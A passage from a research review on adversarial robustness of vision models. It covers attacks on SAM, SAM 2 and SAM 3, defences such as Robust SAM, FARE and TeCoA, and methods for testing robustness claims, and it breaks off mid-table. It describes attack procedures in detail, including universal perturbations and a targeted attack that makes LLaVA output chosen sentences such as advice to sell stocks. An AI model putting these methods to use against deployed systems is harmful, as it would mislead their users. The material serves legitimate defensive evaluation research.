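SAM 2 at first looked much harder to fool than SAM. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the DarkSAM attack, with a perturbation limit of 10/255, removed 98% of SAM's score on two video datasets but only 22% of SAM 2's. Long and colleagues saw a smaller gap when they attacked the encoder features that matter most for both point and box prompts. With a limit of 16/255, their attack succeeded on 76% of SA-1B images against SAM and 37% against SAM 2.

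SAM 2's memory of earlier frames partly protects it. When Zhou, Hu and colleagues altered one frame in the middle of a video, SAM 2 still had clean features from the earlier frames and segmented the object well. Their attack, UAP-SAM2, therefore adds the same perturbation to every frame. The perturbation makes SAM 2 confuse the object with the background, moves each frame's features away from the originals, and makes the features of consecutive frames less similar. With point prompts, it cut the smallest SAM 2 model's average mIoU on three video datasets from over 76% to 38%.

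They also concluded that altering only the first frame has a limited effect, which now looks wrong. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) altered just the first frame of 104 clips, each 100 frames long, at a budget of only 4/255. Tracking quality, the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes around the object, fell from 0.836 to 0.076. SAM 2 returned no mask in most frames where the object was visible.

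The two papers disagree because they used different attacks. Zhou, Hu and colleagues tested the idea with DarkSAM, which was designed for still images. When Gebremedhin and colleagues gave DarkSAM the same single frame, it lowered tracking quality only to 0.803. Their method, DistractAttack, runs a clean and an attacked copy of the tracker side by side and searches for distractors, other regions that SAM 2 might mistake for the object. It looks for regions with similar features, regions in the decoder's rejected masks, and regions that attract attention as confidence falls. It then weakens the true mask and makes the object's features resemble those of the distractors.

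The attacker needs SAM 2's weights and must compute a new perturbation for each video. The strongest version of the attack also uses the next 20 frames, but a version using only the first frame still cut quality to 0.131. The perturbations transferred well to four trackers with modified memory, but all four run on the same SAM 2.1 weights.

### Why a good mask isn't enough in SAM 3

For each candidate mask, SAM 3 computes

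s = σ(query) × σ(presence),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The query value belongs to one candidate, while all candidates for a phrase share the same presence value. SAM 3 keeps a mask only if s exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 in the tests below.

Suppose a user asks for "dog", and one candidate mask outlines a dog perfectly. With a query value of 3 and a presence value of 2, its score is 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.84, and SAM 3 keeps it. If an attack lowers presence to −1, the score becomes 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.26, and SAM 3 discards the mask, although the outline is as good as before. Once presence drops below zero, no candidate can pass, because a candidate's score can't exceed σ(presence).

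This helps explain why older attacks on masks can have little effect on SAM 3. Changing the decoder's pixel values directly changes the result in SAM, but in SAM 3 a perturbation can disturb those values and still leave the score above the threshold. Older attacks also optimise for point and box prompts, whereas SAM 3 passes a phrase through a text encoder and the detector.

### Universal Concept Disruption

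Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, published an attack in August that targets the whole procedure. UCD learns one perturbation for all images and phrases by minimising

0.5 · L_score + 0.15 · L_area + 0.5 · L_overlap − D_feature

within a budget of 8/255. The terms are:

- **Feature:** D_feature is the squared distance between the clean and attacked image features, divided by the squared length of the clean features. The minus sign means that the attack makes this distance as large as possible.
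- **Score:** L_score averages how far the ten highest values of s exceed a chosen margin. It pushes down query and presence together.
- **Area:** L_area is the average share of the image that the three highest-scoring masks cover, so minimising it shrinks them.
- **Overlap:** L_overlap compares each of those masks with the best-matching clean mask. It uses the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. This moves surviving masks off the objects, which shrinking alone might not do.

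Wang and colleagues trained the perturbation on 100 images with up to four phrases each, and gave the older attacks the same data, budget and training schedule. The results below are averages. Mask AP (average precision) is higher when a model finds every object, outlines it accurately and scores it above false detections. cgF₁, SAM 3's own measure, also uses phrases for things that aren't in the picture.

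| Attack | Originally built for | Mask AP, five datasets (%) | cgF₁, two datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| DarkSAM | SAM | 59.52 | 50.24 |
| UAP-SAM2 | SAM 2 | 56.82 | 46.20 |
| Cross-prompt attack by Long and colleagues | SAM and SAM 2 | 47.54 | 28.44 |
| GRAT | SAM and models derived from it | 21.76 | 22.24 |
| UCD | SAM 3 | 18.73 | 20.49 |

DarkSAM had no measurable effect. But GRAT, from 2024, came within about three points of UCD, so an attack can do serious damage without targeting the presence score.

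Presence also mattered less in the ablations than the paper's argument implies. Attacking presence alone left mask AP at 57.34%, hardly below the clean score. Attacking the query values alone lowered it to 37.45%, and attacking both lowered it to the full attack's 18.73%. The presence-only attack evidently did not usually push presence below zero, because that would have removed nearly all the masks. Removing the feature term weakened UCD more than removing any other term, so much of the damage seems to come through the image encoder, as it did with SAM.

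Training with text helped but wasn't essential. Replacing the phrases with grids of points still lowered mask AP to 26–28%. The number of phrases mattered more, since using one per image instead of four left mask AP at 46.00%.

The perturbation budget made the biggest difference. UCD lowered mask AP only to 56.73% at 4/255, but to 5.81% at 16/255. UCD is therefore weak evidence that very faint universal perturbations threaten SAM 3.

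Each test used only 100 images per dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged results over three random samples but don't report how much the results varied between them. A fall of 40 points is far too large to be due to sampling, but the three-point lead over GRAT is less certain, especially as the gap was under 1.5 points on two of the five datasets. The attacker also had SAM 3's weights, so the results are weak evidence about versions that a company has fine-tuned. The only test of transfer to another model used SAM 3.1, a close relative, and the same perturbation cut its mask AP from 45.75% to 13.66%.

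### The September attack

A month later, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvPCS, which attacks points, boxes and text together. During training, it generates several versions of each prompt and uses the one that SAM 3 responds to most strongly. For text, a language model writes paraphrases, and for boxes, the attack tries sizes up to 30% larger. It then pushes the presence value and the candidates' values towards −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. For video, it also makes the memory change differently from frame to frame than it does in the clean video.

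At 10/255, AdvPCS cut SAM 3's mIoU on video with text prompts from 68.5% to 0.0%. On three other video datasets, mIoU under attack averaged 7.5% with a single point as the prompt, about 20% with four or five points, and 35% with boxes. A box already shows where the object is, which probably makes the object harder to hide. The text-prompt test used SA-CO, the dataset that also supplied the training videos, whereas UCD also worked on datasets absent from its training.

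The September results conflict with the August claim that older attacks barely work on SAM 3. In the September test, UAP-SAM2 reduced SAM 3 to 1.18% mIoU on SA-CO with text prompts. The budget was slightly larger than in August, but the amount of training differed far more. In August, UCD and the attacks compared with it were trained with 200 updates, two on each of 100 images. In September, AdvPCS and the attacks compared with it were trained with 15 passes through 1,500 frames, or 22,500 frame presentations. AdvPCS also did substantial damage at 4/255, where UCD did almost none. The measures and data differ, so this comparison is rough, but the older attacks in the August test were probably undertrained. SAM 3's design may slow such attacks without stopping them.

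### ASAM and its diffusion-made images

Li, Xiao and Tang (2024), at the phone maker vivo, developed *ASAM* to improve SAM's ordinary segmentation, though researchers often list it as a defence. They noted that adversarial training often makes image models less accurate on clean images but can make language models more accurate. They suspected that this is because adversarial text resembles real mistakes, such as misspellings, while adversarial pixel noise doesn't resemble anything a camera produces.

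ASAM therefore makes its training examples with Stable Diffusion, an image generator:

1. Write a caption for a real image and run the generator backwards, to find the noise from which it would produce that image.
2. Tune the generator's empty-prompt inputs so that it reproduces the image accurately.
3. Change the noise slightly, within a fixed limit, in the direction that makes SAM's mask worse.
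4. Generate a new image from the altered noise. ControlNet, an add-on that controls the layout of generated images, keeps the objects in the shapes of the original masks.
5. Fine-tune a small part of SAM on the new images, with the original masks as the correct answers.

The limit in step 3 applies to the generator's noise, not to the pixels, so the new image can differ visibly from the old one. The method used 1% of SA-1B, or about 110,000 images, and vivo's project page for *ASAM* (2024) lists eight A6000 GPUs as the hardware. Li and colleagues evaluated the method on 14 segmentation datasets and report broad improvements.

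ASAM's improvements on unusual, realistic pictures are a good reason to use it, but they aren't evidence that it is secure against attacks such as PGD.

### Robust SAM and its 512 parameters

Robust SAM does target pixel attacks. Long and colleagues adapt the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's image encoder, which contain about 600,000 of the model's 94 million parameters. They factor each layer's weight matrix as

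W = U P Vᵀ,

where U and V contain fixed patterns and P is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Each singular value sets how strongly one input pattern contributes to one output pattern. Training changes only these values, 512 in all, so the defence can strengthen or weaken existing patterns but can't create new ones. The training data consists of attacked images from VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, with their correct masks.

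Long and colleagues claim that their defence improves mask overlap (mIoU) under attack by at least 15%. Their detailed results are better, with gains of 20 to 30 percentage points across three attacks and four datasets at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Against their own cross-prompt attack, for example, mIoU on SA-1B rose from 8.1% to 36.0%, which is still far below full overlap with the correct masks.

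With box prompts, Robust SAM lowered mIoU on clean images from 94.0% to 74.0% on SA-1B and from 87.1% to 80.9% on VOC. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered it further, to 58.0% and 63.4%. With point prompts, however, Robust SAM raised mIoU on VOC from 53.5% to 71.3%. A point on a sleeve could mean the sleeve or the whole person, and training on VOC probably taught the model to prefer whole objects.

Long and colleagues don't describe any attack designed against the defended model, so their gains may mainly show that perturbations made for the old singular values work less well on the new ones.

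### What has worked on SAM 2 and SAM 3

Gebremedhin and colleagues ran the missing test on SAM 2.1. They applied Robust SAM's method to SAM 2.1's encoder, then recomputed DistractAttack against the defended model. They also tried a training-free defence that gives more weight to memories SAM 2 stored with high confidence. The figures measure tracking quality, which was 0.836 for the undefended model on clean video.

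| Defence | Same perturbation on every frame, 8/255 | First frame only, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.076 |
| Memory weighting | 0.476 | 0.101 |
| Robust SAM's method | 0.515 | 0.129 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.133 |

Robust SAM's method recovered about 23% of the lost quality when the attacker altered every frame, and 7% when the attacker altered only the first. It might have done better if Gebremedhin and colleagues had trained it on DistractAttack instead of the older cross-prompt attack.

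UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS tested pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, and image corruptions such as spatter as defences. Neither helped. Heavier pruning or corruption lowered the score on clean inputs, while the score under attack stayed low.

Wang and colleagues tried three defences on SAM 3. One prompts the model for the same object with four phrasings, such as "a photo of" the object, and keeps masks with a high average score. This cut mask AP on clean images to 16.55%, lower than undefended SAM 3 scored under attack. Another defence, for video, rejects masks whose scores or positions are unstable. It reduced the effect of the attack, but the defended model did worse on clean video (31.44%) than the undefended model did under attack (43.45%).

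Fine-tuning the detection head on clean and attacked images preserved clean accuracy, at 60.62%, but raised mask AP under the original UCD perturbation only from 18.73% to 20.84%. When Wang and colleagues trained a new perturbation against the defended model, mask AP was higher, at 32.28%. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the old perturbation, so a new attack that does less damage is clearly not strong enough. The fine-tuning also left the image encoder frozen, although UCD's feature term, which attacks that encoder, contributed most to the damage. Adversarially fine-tuning the encoder would be a more obvious defence to try next.

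## How should a claim of robustness be tested?

In a paper, "robust" may mean that a model copes with ordinary degradation such as compression and blur, copes with unusual objects and settings, or withstands an attacker. A model can be robust in one of these senses but not another. Pulfer and colleagues trained a classifier on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S. The classifier scored 96.3% on clean images and 95.8% after heavy JPEG compression, but 0.0% under attack. A segmenter on the same encoder scored 81.4% on clean images, 81.2% after compression and 11.8% under attack.

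A claim of robustness has to specify both the edit and the task, because even ordinary degradation can affect one task more than another. Shrinking the pictures to 98 × 98 pixels lowered the classifier's score by 8 points and the segmenter's by 20.

### Ordinary edits

Accuracy after an edit depends on the head as well as the encoder. Liu and colleagues proposed a measure called DivergenceRadius that needs only the encoder. They apply one kind of edit to an image at several strengths and scale every embedding to length 1. The score is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all these embeddings. It is 0 if the edit never changes the embedding, and it can't exceed 1.

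A simpler measure would use the lowest cosine similarity between any two embeddings, but this can understate how far they have spread. If three embeddings point 120° apart, they cancel out. Their lowest similarity is −0.5, which corresponds to a spread of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the smallest ball around them has a radius of 1.

Neither CLIP nor DINOv2 was consistently more stable when each edit was applied at five strengths. On ImageNet pictures, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for the DINOv2 model of the same size. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

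Accuracy fell roughly in line with the radius, so a developer can use the measure to spot troublesome edits before training a head. The link is only approximate. Liu and colleagues write that defocus blur produced both the largest radius and the largest loss of accuracy, but their figures for CLIP show a bigger loss from glass blur (9.4 points, compared with 8.3 for defocus blur). DivergenceRadius also can't show how a model would fare under attack, because it samples a few points along a path the tester chose, while an attacker searches for the most harmful direction.

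### Natural changes

Unedited photographs can also be difficult. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models on classification, segmentation and question answering. Six were CLIP encoders that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned. These did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, and SigLIP 2 did best overall.

The hardened encoders scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 models get wrong and people mostly get right. They scored 31.6% on RTA-100, whose images show objects with misleading words attached.

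Jia and colleagues describe all their test sets as "natural", but only ImageNet-A fits the usual meaning. RTA-100 contains typographic attacks. For another set, they used an image generator and a search algorithm to find prompts that produced pictures classifiers got wrong, such as pictures of green dogs wearing clothes in fog. Ordinary CLIP scored 38.25% on that set.

A closer comparison supports their main finding. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) tested the same ViT-L/14 encoder before and after four versions of adversarial fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, accuracy fell from 87.9% to between 74.3% and 85.5%. On sketches the change was smaller, from 59.6% to between 54.2% and 59.7%. A defence can therefore make a model more robust to small pixel changes but worse at recognising unusual pictures, and testing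 only one of these will not reveal the trade-off.

### Why robust accuracy can only be too high

A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and testing with more attacks can only lower the measured value or leave it unchanged.

Suppose a model classifies 100 clean images correctly. Attack A makes it misclassify 60 of them and attack B makes it misclassify 50, but 35 images are in both groups, so together the attacks succeed on 75. Robust accuracy is therefore 25%. Testing with only A would give 40%, and testing with only B would give 50%. Averaging these to get 45% would also be wrong, because an attacker can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works.

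### Too few steps or the wrong loss

Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA, with its ordinary CLIP encoder, output one of six exact sentences, such as advice to sell stocks. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the attack succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 steps and 100% of the time with 10,000. A test with only 500 steps could therefore make a useless defence appear to stop about 40% of attacks.

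Running an attack for more steps doesn't always make it stronger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD with a fixed step size often stops making progress after a few steps. They also showed that attacks using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, have trouble when the model is very confident, because the gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to wrong answers and so almost vanishes.

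For example, if a model gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, the wrong answers have a combined probability of 13%, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but it reduces the probability of a wrong answer to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer rounds to zero at normal precision. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence, where dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

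Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. After multiplication by 100 it is −200/400, which is still −0.5.

For encoders, an attacker can also choose whether the loss targets the embedding or the output of a head. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested a hardened DINOv2 encoder that did well against embedding attacks but failed when they attacked the classifier's output, so reporting only the embedding attack would have made the defence look excellent.

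### Defences that hide their gradients

Some defences make gradients useless without making the model any harder to fool, which researchers call gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways this can happen, and a remedy for each:

- The defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged. This works well when the step only cleans the image slightly, because its output is then close to its input.
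- The defence changes the image or the model at random, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- The defence repeats a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, to avoid computing the gradient through the repetitions.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training, which didn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

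They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The fine-tuned SAM 3 detector described earlier showed a similar sign, because an old perturbation harmed it more than one trained specifically against it.

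A defence can show none of these signs and still depend on gradient masking, because the signs don't cover every kind of masking. Researchers nevertheless later began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

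### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning it for each model. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which changes square areas at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

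Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points (after steps 22, 41 and 57 of 100, then more often). If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

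AutoAttack works for zero-shot classification with CLIP, where every class has a score. Its DLR loss needs at least three classes, however, so Schlarmann and colleagues couldn't use that loss on a tumour dataset with two. AutoAttack is less suited to captions, masks and search results, which have no fixed list of class scores.

### Attacks designed for one defence

If a system cleans each image before encoding it, an adaptive attacker includes the cleaning step when computing gradients. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers reported some kind of adaptive test, but many of the tests were poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to the level of an undefended model.

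The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other papers used a loss that didn't measure success properly, so even maximising it perfectly might not have produced a wrong answer. The distance between embeddings can have the same flaw, as the class-token attack on DINOv2 showed.

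Tramèr and colleagues recommend testing defences that detect adversarial examples by altering an image so that its features at some inner layer match those of an ordinary image from another class. The altered image then looks normal to a detector that examines those features. This is close to the "threat image" method of attacking encoders.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates part of the work by searching for good combinations of existing attacks, but someone still has to find the weak point of a new defence. Language models can now write and debug attack code, so the 2020 conclusion may no longer hold.

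The usual standard for testing a classifier is now at least AutoAttack, plus an adaptive attack if the defence adds anything unusual. Much research on encoders falls short of this. For example, Fu and Zhang's comparison of six CLIP defences used a single ten-step PGD attack.

### A staged attack on vision-language models

Testing a vision-language model thoroughly is expensive because every step of the attack runs through the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the cost by using cheap attacks first and saving expensive ones for the images that survived. For captions, where each image comes with five written by people, the procedure is:

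1. Run 100 steps of Auto-PGD against one of the human captions, at half precision (16-bit numbers), to make the model's output less like it.
2. Score the model's new caption with CIDEr. If the score is below a threshold, which is 10 on the COCO dataset, count the image as broken and stop attacking it.
3. Repeat with the other four captions on the remaining images.
4. For each image that survives, take the perturbation that lowered the score most and continue the attack from there at single precision (32-bit numbers). This is slower but stronger.

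For question answering, the attack uses the five most common human answers instead of captions. It then tries to force the answer "Maybe" and, on one of the two datasets, also "Word".

The comparison below uses OpenFlamingo with 200 images per dataset and a perturbation budget of 2/255. The older method runs one attack at single precision on every image.

| Attack | Average running time | Captions, ordinary CLIP | Captions, hardened CLIP | Questions, hardened CLIP (%) |
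|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older single attack | 5 h 8 min | 5.7 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
| Staged attack | 40 min | 1.3 | 30.4 | 26.3 |

Both attacks ruined the captions from the model with ordinary CLIP, so testing only that model would have made them look almost equally strong. With the hardened encoder, captions scored more than twice as high under the older attack as under the newer one. An attack that breaks an undefended model can therefore be far too weak to test a defended one.

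The staged attack also does less damage than it could, because it stops once an image's score falls below 10. The caption score of 30.4 could therefore be several points too high, though this error is small compared with the error from using the older attack.

### How many images are enough?

Attacks are slow, so researchers often run them on a sample. If a model answers correctly on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

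1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A robust accuracy of 20% on 100 images has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 8 points, so the true figure could be from 12% to 28%. With 500 images the margin is 3.5 points, and with 1,000 it is 2.5. If two defences score 20% and 25% on different samples of 100 images, we can't tell which is better. Testing both on the same images helps, because neither defence then gets an easier set.

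The formula fails when an attack never succeeds. Schlarmann and colleagues call two of their hardened encoders "completely robust" to the attack that forces a model to output an exact sentence, after 0 successes in 150 attempts at 4/255. Zero successes in n attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/n, which here is 2%. For each of the six sentences, which had 25 attempts, the limit is about 11%.

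These margins cover only the sampling error from the choice of test images, not the error from using a weak attack, which can be far larger and always overstates robustness.

### Judging robustness without an attack

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposed Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), a test that doesn't attack the model. It is based on the idea that a robust model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its answer is to each pixel, follow the outlines of objects, while a weaker model's gradients are scattered. SGA computes these gradients for each test image, finds the edges in the resulting map and in the image itself, and measures how well the two sets of edges match. Ten unlabelled images are enough, even if they are unrelated to the model's task.

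Wang and colleagues tested SGA by checking whether it ranked each pair of models in a group in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack did. Guessing would match the PGD order for 50% of pairs.

| Group | Models | Agreement using face pictures (%) | Agreement using pictures of places (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, L2 attacks | 13 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Classifiers, L∞ attacks | 14 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
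| Image-text encoders | 7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |
| Vision-language models | 5 | 76.2 | 69.9 |

On average, SGA put 83.7% of model pairs in the right order of robustness. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions of the gradient values, this fell to 62.1%, so the spatial pattern carries information about robustness. But the results are weakest for vision-language models, which are the most relevant here. The five tested make only ten pairs, and SGA ordered about seven of them correctly.

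Choosing the best settings with hindsight raises the average to 97.8%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of the method's potential. This isn't strong evidence, because with 4,608 settings to choose from, some would match ten pairs well by luck.

SGA ranked all five vision-language models in 104 seconds on one GPU, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test a single classifier on 1,000 images. A developer with hundreds of versions of a model could use SGA to decide which to attack first.

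SGA can't replace the attack, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It ranks models within a group but doesn't estimate how often an attacker would succeed at a given budget. It can also be badly wrong about a particular model. An adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder ranked first of seven under PGD but usually fifth under SGA. PGD might have overrated that encoder, and the obvious way to check would be to run a stronger attack. SGA also relies entirely on gradients, so a defence that distorts them could distort the score.

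### Shared benchmarks

The best-known shared test is RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, the leaderboard covered more than 120 models by 2022. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best-known robust accuracy, so a stronger attack can correct an earlier result.

RobustBench can't show how one encoder performs across several tasks. Other tests cover parts of this. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked DINO and DINOv2 through classification, segmentation and depth heads, but didn't include CLIP. Jia and colleagues compared CLIP, SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2 on three tasks, but didn't use pixel attacks. SCAM tests robustness to handwritten words.

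There doesn't seem to be a regularly updated leaderboard for attacks on the same set of encoders through several heads. Anyone building one would have to decide whether to train a new head for every encoder or test each hardened encoder with the head made for the original. New heads would show what a developer could achieve by starting again, while existing heads would show what happens when someone replaces only the encoder.

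## How much robustness does adversarial training give an encoder?

In adversarial training, a developer repeatedly attacks a model while it learns and trains it to give the right output for the attacked images. This can be done briefly to an already released encoder (adversarial fine-tuning) or throughout pre-training (adversarial pre-training). Fine-tuning takes little compute and gives partial protection. Adversarial pre-training gives much more protection, but takes far more compute. In the closest available comparison, it preserved about three times as much caption quality as fine-tuning under a strong attack. Nearly all the evidence on both approaches comes from CLIP-type encoders.

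### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, the first method for CLIP, in 2023. It treats CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Write φ for the image encoder, ψ(tₖ) for the text embedding of class k, y for the correct class, and z for an altered copy of image x. For each training image, PGD looks for the z within the perturbation budget that maximises

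−log [exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)))].

Training then adjusts φ to make this loss smaller. The text encoder doesn't change.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses neither class names nor the text encoder. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and replaces the loss with

‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖².

PGD perturbs an image to move its embedding as far as possible from the clean image's original embedding, and training then reduces that distance. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would produce the original embedding for both clean and attacked images, and every existing head would work without retraining.

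TeCoA can erase distinctions that ImageNet's 1,000 class texts don't cover, a problem that FARE largely avoids. TeCoA compares only those classes, so training penalises the encoder for confusing a sports car with a pickup truck, but not for confusing two makes of sports car. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested both methods with a training budget of 2/255. TeCoA raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 80.1%, but lowered it on a dataset of car models from 77.9% to 50.2%. FARE scored 74.5% on ImageNet and 70.5% on the car dataset.

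The other problem is that cosine similarity ignores length. If training tripled the length of an embedding, CLIP's classifications would stay the same, but a vision-language model that uses the raw embedding would receive values three times as large.

### What FARE's theorem guarantees

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that for any text t,

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t))| ≤ 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / max(‖φ(x)‖, ‖φ₀(x)‖).

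If both embeddings have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart, the image's similarity to any sentence can have changed by at most 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1. This holds even for sentences that never appeared in training, which is why FARE can preserve zero-shot classification without using text. The inequality applies to any two image embeddings, including the embedding of an attacked image.

This doesn't make FARE a certified defence. The theorem limits how much similarity can change for a given distance between embeddings, but it doesn't guarantee that the distance will be small for a new image, or stay small under an attack stronger than the ten-step PGD used in training. A change of 0.1 in cosine similarity can also matter a great deal, since Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, found that the average similarity between an ImageNet picture and the text for its class was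 only 0.285.

### FARE's results in 2024

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 for two epochs on ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. That figure matches a rough count of passes through the model. Ten attack steps and one update make 11 passes per image, so two epochs over 1.28 million images take about 28 million passes. CLIP's original training took 12.8 billion, from 32 epochs over 400 million image-text pairs.

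They then replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and left everything else unchanged. Each score below is an average of CIDEr on two captioning datasets and accuracy on two question-answering datasets, so the scores are useful only for comparing rows.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Training budget | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | – | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
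| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE beat TeCoA on both clean and attacked images, and a system that already used CLIP could adopt it by swapping one file. But under attacks at 4/255, even the better FARE model kept only about 40% of its clean score. These results are now mainly a baseline for newer methods.

### Better text and more varied images

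Much of the later work tries to broaden the attacks used in training. Waseda and colleagues found that TeCoA's attack lowered an image's similarity to its class text from 0.285 to 0.120, but its similarity to a full caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. An encoder trained on such images therefore learns less about protecting the rest of the picture's content. FARE's attack lowered the caption similarity further, to 0.157, and the class similarity less, to 0.170.

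Waseda and colleagues' method, QT-AFT, writes captions for ImageNet with a vision-language model, then attacks each image's match with both its caption and its original embedding. The attack lowered caption similarity to 0.091. After training, average clean accuracy on 16 other datasets was 51.6%, compared with 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA. Waseda and colleagues report that QT-AFT had the best robust accuracy on 12 of the 16 datasets at a perturbation size of 4/255.

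Four methods from 2026 take different approaches:

- CARE, from Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, trains a TeCoA-style encoder and a FARE-style encoder side by side. After every step, it moves a third encoder's weights 0.1% of the way towards the average of the two. Extra loss terms keep the two encoders' outputs on clean images similar, because averaging the weights of very different models works badly.
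- DAFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, adds captions to FARE's loss. The attacked image has to match its own caption better than the most similar wrong caption in the batch. (The paper presents this use of captions as new, but QT-AFT had already used them in 2025.)
- AdvFLYP, from Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, returns to CLIP's original task of matching web images with their texts, but attacks the images first. Its full version also limits how far the embeddings and the matching probabilities may drift.
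- SAFT, from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, has a language model describe each class, keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name, and attacks the image's average similarity to them.

The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on datasets that the methods didn't train on. Only figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Training images | Encoder | Training and test budget | Clean, ordinary CLIP → method (%) | Under attack, best rival → method (%) |
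|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | ImageNet | ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 73.1 → 62.2 | FARE 32.4 → 34.5 |
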